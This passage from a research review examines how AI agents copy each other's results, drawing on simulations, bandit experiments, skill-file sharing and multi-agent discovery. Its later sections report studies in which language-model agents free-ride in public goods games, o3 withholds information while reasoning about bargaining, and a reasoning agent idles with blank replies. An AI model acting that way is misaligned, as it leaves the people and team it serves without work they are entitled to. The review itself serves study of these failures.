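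Critical learning was also the most successful change on the human side in Collins and colleagues' simulations. A critical learner copies the AI system, then tries alone if the copy fails, and so ends up wrong only if both attempts fail. Suppose 88.8% of the population has the right behaviour. Copying then fails about 12% of the time and learning alone fails 37.3% of the time, so both fail about 4.5% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 95.5% by the survival rate of 0.93 gives 88.8% again, so the formulas put the equilibrium at about 0.89 instead of 0.58. In the simulations, critical learning raised the level at all three rates of change, though by less when the world changed very quickly.

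Collins and colleagues tested a similar-sounding remedy, making the AI system unavailable whenever its expected success was lower than that of learning alone. People used it much less, but the population's level didn't change. That rule relies on the system's average quality before anyone sees an answer, whereas a critical learner can keep good answers and reject bad ones.

AI agents can learn critically if they can tell whether a copied result works. The simulated people could always tell. A coding agent often can too, because it can run the program it copied, although passing a few tests doesn't prove it is correct. An agent that copies a market forecast may not find out for months whether it was right. Agents also have to do the checking, since a tester that could run the program but approves it unread is still a pure copier.

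The order in which an agent tries copying and learning alone also matters. Rendell and colleagues compared critical learners, which copy first and try alone only if that fails, with conditional learners, which do the reverse. When neighbours faced the same conditions, critical learners had the advantage. When conditions varied from place to place, a neighbour's behaviour was more often unsuitable, so critical learners more often had to make both attempts. Conditional learners then did better unless learning alone took a lot of effort. By analogy, agents working on nearly identical tasks would do well to start from each other's results, while agents on loosely related tasks may do better to try alone first.

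Even when a mixture of copying and searching beats searching alone, individuals may copy too much for the good of the group. Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, modelled agents that each look for the one good option among many, either by searching at random or by copying an agent that knows it. The good option changes from time to time. In one of their examples, there are ten agents, a search succeeds 30% of the time, and copying succeeds 80% of the time as long as somebody knows the answer. The chance that the good option changes is 2% each time an agent takes a turn. Their formulas give these results:

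| How often an agent without the answer copies | Share of the time an agent knows the good option |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 60% |
| 71% of the time (equilibrium) | 64% |
| 48% of the time (best for the group) | 67% |

At equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing how often it copies. The group outperforms ten agents learning alone, so the paradox no longer holds. But the group gets little more than half of the available improvement, because each agent ignores how its own searching benefits the others.

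### Choosing what to copy

The computer tournament in *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) gave stronger support to copying. It offered a €10,000 prize for the best learning strategy and received 104 entries. Each simulated agent could learn any of 100 behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour to learn its payoff, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents received payoffs only when they used a behaviour they already knew. Those with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce, so successful strategies spread. All entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under many different conditions.

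The best strategies learned almost entirely by observing others. The winner, *discountmachine*, gave less weight to older information. Successful strategies spent little time learning and did it mainly when payoffs had dropped, a sign that the world had changed. Observing took one round, the same as trying something new, so copying didn't win by taking less time.

Copying won because agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew. An agent that copied another at random therefore got a behaviour that had already been selected, while one that tried something new got a random behaviour. Rogers' model has no such selection, because a snerdwump has only one behaviour and keeps using it even if it no longer works.

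The tournament doesn't show that the winning strategy benefits the group. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that copying raised average fitness only when agents did it as efficiently as the best entries. The benefit also depended on copying errors, because observers sometimes picked up a different behaviour from the one they saw. These errors were an important source of new behaviours in populations where hardly anyone experimented. When the organisers removed them, strategies that copied more were associated with lower average fitness (correlation −0.30). Agents that copy a file perfectly don't produce this accidental variety, so somebody has to introduce changes deliberately.

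Heavy copying in the tournament reduced the range of behaviours agents used, but the population as a whole knew more behaviours and kept them for longer. When the environment changed, agents could fall back on behaviours they knew but weren't using. A shared store for AI agents could have a similar advantage if it keeps alternatives as well as the currently preferred method.

Whether AI agents benefit from the tournament's filter depends on what they share. An agent that tries five methods and posts the best one has done some of the selection for whoever copies it, but an agent that posts its first answer has not. When a store mixes both kinds of result, a copier can't tell from the store which ones were selected.

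Copiers can also choose whom to copy. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (Pérez Velilla and Smaldino, 2026) models a population in which different groups need different behaviours and everyone carries a visible marker of their group. Suppose half the people a learner could copy share the learner's marker. If their behaviour suits the learner 80% of the time and everyone else's does 40% of the time, copying at random succeeds 60% of the time, while copying only people with the same marker succeeds 80% of the time. Choosing this way can make copying worthwhile even when it takes more effort than learning alone. If sharing a marker predicts unsuitable behaviour, learners do better to copy people with a different one.

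For AI agents, the marker could be a record of who produced a result, when, for what task and with which tests. The record would have to give some indication of whether the result suits the new task.

In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used a central system to choose how each person learned. They extended Collins and colleagues' simulation to three AI systems. One learned from the people who had just copied, one from those who had just learned alone, and one from everyone. When people chose at random among copying another person, copying an AI system and learning alone, the population's level settled at 0.578. Adding a router that tracked how well each person and each way of learning was doing, and told each person what to do next, raised the level to 0.926, even though people could learn only from others nearby and one of the AI systems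 was always unavailable. If the survival rate of 0.93 limits the level as it does in Collins and colleagues' formulas, this is close to the maximum.

Routing adds work because the router needs current information about which agents are answering correctly. In the simulation it could track this directly, but a real router needs some way to score answers, which is often the hard part of the original task. Bhatt and colleagues also show that routing helps only if the available agents differ in performance or cost. Routing among ten copies of one model that have all seen the same information therefore doesn't help, although it might if the copies have tested different methods.

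Bhatt and colleagues also tested routing with people, who answered mathematics questions and could hand any question to a language model or another person, for a price. In a pilot, people without help averaged about 60% correct. Participants who decided for themselves when to hand over a question got 58%, and those who received suggestions got about 61%. The suggestions made up for people's poor choices, but the gain was far smaller than in the simulation. When participants also had to hand over the next question of the same type after making a mistake, they got 65.2%.

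### Building on what others have made

In Rogers' model, copied information can only lose value with time. According to Nakayama and colleagues, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied in 1995 that Rogers' result is unsurprising if the only benefit of copying is that individuals avoid having to learn for themselves. Copying can make a population better off if it also improves the information that individuals get from their own learning. Someone who starts from a working method can improve it instead of rediscovering it.

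*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examines contests in which entrants could reuse each other's code. Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier submission, and at least half of the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. Entrants mostly copied the current leader. Half of all entries had a similarity to the leading entry above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical. Almost everyone was a copier by the standards of Rogers' model, but many also changed what they copied.

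Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, see this episode as showing how much a simple model of individuals can distort conclusions about groups. The copiers in Rogers' model can't switch between copying and learning on their own, choose whom to copy, or combine someone else's idea with their own. People do all three, and language-model agents can too.

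Whether AI agents improve on what they copy depends largely on their setup. A coding agent that receives a colleague's program, a test suite and an instruction to improve the score is in much the same position as a contest entrant. Other agents rewrite what they receive but cannot tell whether they have improved it. Their changes add variety, but the group cannot build on them unless a later agent can tell the good changes from the bad.

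## Do AI agents search less when they can see each other's results?

Language-model agents generally try fewer different things when they can see each other's results, although this doesn't always leave the group worse off. In the most direct test, Jha and colleagues gave each agent its own reward, so it could choose whether to copy and had no obligation to search for the others' benefit.

Their first experiment, described earlier, with ten agents and 25 options, adapts the tournament that *discountmachine* won. Each option's average payoff stayed the same, but individual payoffs varied around it. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look up one peer's choice and payoff from the previous round before making its own choice. There was no fixed penalty for looking, but each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for everything it wrote, including its reasoning about whether to look and at whom. Unused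 tokens did not carry over, and an agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing.

### Counting the search behind each copy

Copying is cheap for the copier because another agent has already paid for the search. Jha and colleagues therefore counted the tokens of the whole group. For groups that had each spent *C* tokens, they calculated

Δ*J*(*C*) = *J*(social, *C*) − *J*(solo, *C*),

where *J* is the average reward per agent in a round. Both groups had the same number of agents, but the solo agents couldn't look at their peers. A positive difference would mean that looking gave the group something the same agents could not have got by searching separately for the same number of tokens.

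Reward per token can be misleading on its own. In their example, one student studies alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. Another learns from a friend, scores 80% after five hours and stops. The second student's score per hour is nearly twice as high because they stopped earlier, not because they learned better.

To test whether peers had anything useful to offer, the researchers also ran a simple algorithm without a language model. It used the upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of rarely tried options, then picks the option with the highest total. One version also used this rule to decide whether to look at a peer and which peer to choose. It earned about 0.26 more per agent per round than the version that couldn't look, mainly because it found good options sooner. The gain persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened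 when they changed every 10.

The three language models did not benefit in the same way. The table compares agents that could look at others' results with solo agents of the same model, with standard errors over eight sets of payoffs.

| Model | Reward per round at equal cost | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −30% ± 13 |
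| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −42% ± 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −52% ± 8 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only GPT-OSS's fall in reward per token was statistically significant. Qwen and Ministral received about as much reward as before but used more tokens. Each model had only eight runs, and by the researchers' rule for gauging sensitivity, the experiment would reliably have detected only a fall of around 43% or more in Qwen's reward per token. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-OSS used its peers inefficiently, but weaker evidence about the other two models.

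### Two faults and two repairs

The GPT-OSS agents chose good options to copy, but as a group they tried too few others. Qwen's agents also used fewer options for much of the run, and they sometimes ran out of tokens while thinking about their peers. They completed a choice in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix each fault, making the same changes for solo and social groups. To stop agents from running out of tokens, they reserved half of each round's tokens for the choice. This raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral then did slightly better with peers than without, but GPT-OSS still did worse with peers.

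To force independent search, they stopped agents from looking on a random 15% of turns and made them pick an option they had neither tried nor seen on those turns. GPT-OSS's agents then used more options, but sharing again gave no reliable advantage. Ministral's reward rose by 1.03 per round in solo groups but only 0.33 in social groups, where the forced turns also led more agents to run out of tokens.

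The repairs didn't teach agents to weigh a peer's findings against their own. Forced search may also be a poor substitute for well-chosen search. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes groups in which better shared information draws too much effort to the leading candidate. In its main model, adding explorers that ignore the information is a losing strategy, and useful variety has to come from evidence. The forced turns in the bandit were uninformed, since an agent knows nothing about an option it has neither tried nor seen results for.

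Agents can also settle too quickly on which peer to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times which of two peers should do a task. Over 30 runs, the agents typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when it was the worse one. The upper confidence bound rule usually settled on the better peer while still trying the other occasionally.

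Agents can find fewer options without earning less, at least for a while. When Jha and colleagues replaced the 25 options with an effectively unlimited number, all three models discovered far fewer options if they could look at peers. GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 more per round, though the standard error was 0.47. The gain disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds or more often. Rogers' paradox would lead us to expect this, because copied information goes out of date.

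### Copying skill files

A skill file contains written instructions that an agent reads before it does a task. Unlike an option in a bandit, it can be improved. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counts more than 2 million skills on one marketplace, about four times as many as six months earlier. People mostly reuse skills by copying and editing the files, and the marketplaces keep no record of which file came from which.

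Jha and colleagues first tried eight fixed procedures for scheduling jobs. Agents with access to peers did better than solo agents when the solo agents had to keep the procedure they started with. Most of the difference disappeared once solo agents could also acquire any of the eight, because peers had helped mainly by being the only way to get a better procedure.

In the main skill experiment, groups of five agents started from the same file and had 49 rounds to improve it. The task was to answer requests with several constraints, which a program could check. In each round, an agent could revise a file, test one again, leave its files alone or copy the file a peer had just used. The researchers ran six groups per condition and scored the files on 200 requests the agents hadn't seen, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint.

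At equal cost, agents with access to peers showed no clear difference in accuracy from agents working alone. The gain was 0.14 ± 0.35 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 ± 0.85 for GLM-5.3-Flash. However, access to peers changed how the agents learned. GLM's agents copied in only 8% of rounds and were on average 1.3 points more accurate than solo agents over the course of learning, though the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's agents copied in 36% of rounds, revised less than solo agents, and reached similar accuracy with about a third fewer tokens. Part of that saving came from the experiment's design, which required a test on 100 requests for every new revision but not for copying a file.

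The researchers then traced each file in use at the end back to the first revision of the shared starting file. In solo groups, the five agents' files came from about five separate first revisions. With copying, they came from one in the GPT-OSS groups and 2.3 on average in the GLM groups. The copiers also contributed, since most of the final files had passed through a sequence where one agent revised the file, another copied it and someone revised it again. By the standard of the foragers in van der Post and colleagues' simulation, these agents were not pure scroungers, but nearly all their work built on a few early discoveries.

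This narrowing didn't reduce accuracy, perhaps because every agent was learning from the same 100 requests and one good line of revisions was enough. The narrowing would matter more if that line stopped improving, or if the agents later needed files for different kinds of work.

The timing of copies also mattered. Jha and colleagues made each agent copy exactly four times, either all in the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. With GLM, agents that spread their copies out finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 points above solo agents. GPT-OSS's results pointed the same way but were too noisy to be conclusive. About a fifth of GLM's early copies were of the unchanged starting file, compared with 4% when copies were spread out, so early copiers often copied before there was any new work to use.

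Two simple rules for when to copy also worked well. One was a random choice between revising and copying a particular peer, and the other used upper confidence bounds. Both needed 76–78% fewer learning tokens than a standard program for improving files alone, and finished within about a point of its accuracy. The second rule was not clearly better than the random one, probably because copying had left the peers with almost identical scores. When the models chose peers themselves, they favoured those listed first, even though those peers' files scored no better than the others'.

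### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more successful group. Researchers gave 45 agents a computer each, a common forum, and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. For comparison, they ran separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

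| | Agents sharing a forum | Separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories, in code the separate agents were not told to search. Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw within the core code. Much of the threefold difference therefore came from letting the other agents search wherever they expected to find flaws, and the separate agents might also have done better with that freedom.

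Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. Those 12 are a small share of the 266 flaws the sharing agents found, but more than half of the 21 the separate agents found. The sharing agents missed the other nine despite using four times as many tokens.

In the bandit, an agent benefits from following a peer because all ten agents can earn from the best option at once. In the flaw-finding task, repeating a peer's find gained nothing, because the agents reviewed each other's reports and a separate arbiter agent then accepted only flaws that were both valid and new. The useful information an agent could get from the others was where and how they had searched. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They also didn't depend directly on each other's work, so a flaw missed by one agent didn't spoil another's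 search.

The comparison changed the search area, the token budget and the amount of communication together, so it can't isolate the effect of sharing, which the bandit experiment tried to do. Anthropic also doesn't report how widely each agent searched.

### When each discovery is a step towards the next

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison and found large gains from sharing in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave identical agents a common directory for messages, results and failures, and compared each team with the best result from the same number of separate agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules the player has to work out, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of the games they attempted. The best of five separate agents solved 2.2%, and matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents and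 almost five times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from a few games. Agents working alone failed all 64 attempts at one of these games, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

Their explanation is that a team can use a different member's success at each step. If *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* takes to find improvement *j*, separate agents finish when the fastest of them has found every improvement alone, while a team moves on as soon as anyone finds the next one:

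*T*(separate) = min over *i* of (sum over *j* of *X*ᵢⱼ)

*T*(team) = sum over *j* of (min over *i* of *X*ᵢⱼ)

The second can't be longer than the first, provided that agents can recognise an improvement, pass it on freely and keep searching independently afterwards. Suppose a task needs five improvements in a row and a lone agent takes ten hours on average to find each, with the same chance of success in every hour. Four agents would take these average times:

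| Arrangement | Hours to finish |
| --- | --- |
| Four separate agents, taking the first to finish | 29 |
| Four sharing agents, all searching differently | 12.5 |
| Four sharing agents in two pairs, each pair duplicating its search | 25 |
| Four sharing agents, all duplicating one search | 50 |

Sharing results cuts search time by more than half if the agents keep searching differently, but makes the group slower than separate agents if they all follow the same approach. To prevent this convergence, Park and colleagues required each agent to claim an approach that no other agent had claimed, adopt a peer's approach only if it was clearly better, and then keep at least one meaningful variation of its own. Jha and colleagues gave their agents no such rules, which may explain some of the difference in results.

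In one favourable case, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours making the smallest possible program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. When one agent found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, but then worked on different parts of it. A version that had fallen behind later contributed to the winning program. The team's final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best program from four agents working separately.

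Sharing did not help everywhere. When five agents split one agent's usual allowance of actions in two of the games, they did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, pairs of sharing agents succeeded 60.7% of the time, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. The benchmark's official checker runs only after the agents have finished, so they often couldn't tell whether a partial result was worth building on. The trial was small, and the separate agents had the advantage of two final attempts, while the sharing pair had one.

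Sharing also helped in other systems where agents could check their work against a score. In Qu, Zheng and colleagues' *CORAL* (2026), four agents shared their attempts, notes and skills while speeding up a program. In 36% of attempts they started from another agent's code. These attempts set a new best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and the group beat the best of four separate runs. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that shared results while improving the training of a small language model reached an error score of 0.9777, against 0.9833 for isolated agents, though they also ran 71 experiments to the isolated agents' 50. The isolated agents followed different paths and ended up with incompatible programs, so nobody could combine their discoveries. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that sharing between two workers sped up the search and brought the weaker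 worker closer to the stronger one, though separate workers could also find strong programs.

### Did independent search fall?

The results from most of these successful systems don't settle that question. Qu and colleagues measured how similar their agents' strategies were by comparing the words in the titles of the agents' attempts. On the programming task, two agents shared 43% of all the words that either had used. We can't tell whether sharing made the agents more alike without the same measurement for agents that worked separately.

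Some loss of independent search is intentional. In *Learning to Share* (2026), a shared memory for parallel teams reduced repeated work, such as searching for the same page, and the teams finished sooner with better results. But being able to see each other's finished work doesn't always keep agents from duplicating it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a CORAL run in which two agents built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The first time, neither agent could see the other's work yet. The second time, one agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have had to reread the note to learn of the plan.

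Copies of one model may also converge without seeing each other's work. When 30 agents in one of Anthropic's experiments started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This makes it hard to interpret the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where nine Claude agents shared findings and code while looking for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon clustered on a few families of methods. When each received a different, deliberately vague starting point, they stayed spread out and closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The undirected agents closed a little under 70%, since Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts their result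 at almost three times the 23% that human researchers achieved. Both groups of agents could share their work, so the clustering may have come from the agents' similarity, from copying, or from both.

*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did include separate agents. On each of 100 problems, five agents running a small Qwen model had ten turns each to find a formula that fitted a few rows of data. The researchers varied only whose answers each agent could see, and when. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

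| What an agent could see | Different formulas per problem (median) | Score compared with separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its own answers | 8.5 | – |
| Everyone's previous answers | 7 | +0.10 (−0.08 to +0.34) |
| One central agent's answers, while the central agent saw everyone's | 5 | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.13) |
| The latest answer of the agent before it in a ring | 2 | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.18) |

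Every kind of sharing reduced the number of formulas, but only the ring clearly did worse, with errors about twice as large. Agents in the ring answered in turn, so a formula could pass through the whole group in one round. But the researchers found no consistent link across problems between producing fewer formulas and scoring worse.

For these scores, Shi and colleagues picked the formula that best fitted the data, choosing from all those the team had produced. When they chose only from the last round, the agents that could see everyone's answers scored 0.75 worse than the separate agents. The agents that saw each other's answers may have abandoned good earlier formulas, or become so alike that their last five answers offered little choice. Either way, their full record still contained formulas about as good as those the separate agents found.

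## How do incentives and training produce agents that leave the work to others?

The experiments on sharing measured how widely agents search, not whether an agent will knowingly hold back effort because it benefits from doing so. Economists test this in people with the public goods game, the common-pot game described earlier. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play it for 15 rounds.

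### The public goods game

Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the total contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. In a group of seven, an agent that contributed *c* tokens therefore earned

20 − *c* + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 7.

A contributed token adds 1.6 to the group's earnings but returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. If every agent contributes either all 20 tokens or none, the payoffs are:

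| Agents contributing | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 32 | – |
| Six | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| One | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| None | – | 20 |

In a group of seven agents, each agent earns 15.4 more by keeping its tokens than by contributing them, whatever the other six do. Yet each earns 12 more when everyone contributes than when nobody does.

At the start of each round, the agents could also choose between two groups with separate pots. In one group, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. If six members each spent one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it had saved. But members can free-ride on punishment too, because the punisher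 gives up tokens while the whole group benefits if the free-rider reforms.

The prompts contained the rules and the recent history but no goal, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The o1 and o3-mini models in the table are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

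| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions that were free-riding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the 2006 experiment that this one adapts contributed 18.3 tokens on average. On the researchers' scale, which includes the tokens for rewards and punishments, each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if no one contributes. GPT-4o's agents earned 48.1, while o1-mini's earned 39.8, about the same as if no one had contributed.

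The option to punish free-riders didn't solve the problem. o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, while Llama almost always chose it. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward only moves a token from one member to another and takes nothing from a free-rider.

The paper's title attributes free-riding to reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. At the low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed, middling amount, which doesn't count as free-riding under the researchers' threshold. Its average contribution also rose with the reasoning setting, in the only comparison within a single model. The researchers ran o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each, to save money. o1-mini is therefore the only solid case of heavy free-riding.

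Even o1-mini may have guessed differently about the goal of the game. One of its explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct. An agent that knows only its payoffs may reasonably assume that it should maximise them. All these models are also old now, since the researchers ran the experiment between January and March 2025.

### Hundreds of agents, and help that costs nothing

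Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three newer but small models in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a public goods game and then turn it into a program. The programs played the game, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 without calling a model in every round. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a selfish one.

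The instruction made a large difference. Across all the histories the researchers simulated, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT contributed about two-thirds of the time, and their selfish ones less than a tenth. The gap was smaller for Gemini, whose collective strategies contributed 39% of the time and selfish ones 14%. In actual play, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, while groups using only GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result.

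Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. When the agents played in groups of four, 40% of users ended up with the collective attitude, and the population achieved 65% of the possible gain. In groups of 64, 11% did, and the population achieved 4%. Both figures also fell as groups got larger in two other games, one about preventing a disaster and one about sharing a renewable resource.

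Small groups did better partly because some of them contained only collective agents, whose high earnings encouraged imitation. The return on contributing also shrinks as a group grows. The game doubled each contribution before dividing it among the group, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Olson's exception for small groups seems to apply here too.

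This experiment shows that small recent models will act selfishly when prompted to, and that selfish agents can spread without further training if users copy whatever earns the most. It doesn't show that newer models free-ride without such prompts.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the reward for selfishness. Ten agents each held different pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task. Agents lost nothing by asking for a piece or sending one, and the sender kept its copy. The instructions told them to maximise the revenue of the whole system. If every agent asked, sent and submitted at once, the group could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

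The researchers tested eight models, mostly from 2025. To separate unwillingness from inability, they also automated each half of the exchange. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of the best possible output.

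| Model | Ordinary play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the tasks but withheld information. The evidence is strong for o3. About 39% of its private reasoning contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised its output by 83%.

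The case is weaker for o3-mini. In ordinary play it sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the system made the requests automatically. A steady unwillingness to share wouldn't cause that drop. The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, perhaps by giving each agent too many messages to handle.

Withholding information isn't free-riding as defined earlier, but o3 had nothing to gain by it, which matters for explanations based on incentives. Its bargaining looks more like behavior carried over from training than a response to the payoffs. Overall capability didn't predict which models cooperated, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. None of these three studies included the strongest models available in late 2026.

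### Credit assignment and the lazy agent

When several agents learn from one shared reward, the training algorithm has to determine which agents' actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe how a shared team reward can produce what they call a lazy agent. They studied reinforcement learning, in which agents try out actions and come to repeat those that bring reward. If one agent learns something useful first, the other agent's experiments get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stop experimenting.

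Their example is a football team of two players who learn from the number of goals the team scores. Suppose one player scores from 30% of its shots and the other from 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one for a shot, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. Training therefore teaches the weaker player not to shoot, so it gets no practice, even if practice would eventually have made it the better scorer. The great tits that arrived late at the puzzle boxes were in a similar position.

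Unlike a free-rider in the public goods game, the weaker player gains no advantage over its partner by holding back, because both receive the same reward and training doesn't penalize effort. It does whatever scores the team the most goals at its current skill level.

Training each agent separately on the team's reward also gives agents credit for their teammates' work. For example, a player that stands still while a teammate scores out of sight receives the same reward as the scorer. Because the player can't see the teammate, standing still seems to have produced the goal. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward.

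Their remedy is to have the algorithm learn a separate value for each agent's action, meaning the future reward it can expect from that action. Training requires only that these values add up to the value for the team:

*Q*(team) ≈ *Q*₁(what agent 1 has seen, its action) + *Q*₂(what agent 2 has seen, its action).

Each agent's value depends on its own observations and actions, so it can't easily account for a goal scored out of the agent's sight. After training, each agent picks the action it values most. In a range of two-player maze tasks, this method worked better than training the agents separately or as one combined agent. An older approach, difference rewards, credits each agent with the effect of its action on the whole team's reward, but it can be impractical because it requires knowing the state of the whole system.

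Sunehag and colleagues also had the agents share one neural network. Two such agents behave identically in identical situations, so neither can become permanently idle while the other works. This protection weakens if the agents receive role labels, because the network can then learn to work in one role and idle in the other. Teams of language-model agents often have this arrangement, with one model playing several roles under different instructions.

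### A reasoning agent that stops reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. The planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and the reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. Both run on the same model with different instructions. Training rewards only a correct final answer and applies that one score to every turn of the conversation.

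The reasoning agent often returned a blank reply or a summary of what the planner had written. The researchers had expected taking turns to discourage such idling, since a useless reply leaves the next agent with less to work from.

In one example, a planner and a reasoning agent had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A reasoning agent that had counted the letters itself could have caught the mistake.

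To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues masked one step of the conversation at a time so that the model couldn't attend to it. They compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the masked step, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the predictions barely change, the step had little influence. This method detects copying as well as blank outputs, because the planner's original message stays visible when a summary of it is masked.

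Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training on the shared reward, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The researchers compared four versions of the team on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | 75.0% |
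| Trained on the shared reward | 74.4% |
| Trained on the shared reward, with a prompt against idling | 75.6% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

The prompt included instructions for the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoning agent, and for the reasoning agent never to return a blank. These instructions partly restored the reasoning agent's influence, which remained below its level before training.

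The scores of the first three versions are too close to show much on their own, since 0.6 points is only three problems. The fall in influence is better evidence of idling. A comparison across seven sets of problems also suggests that working as a team had stopped helping. Training on the shared reward raised the team's average score from 50.2% to 52.0%, but the same model trained to work alone reached 55.1%.

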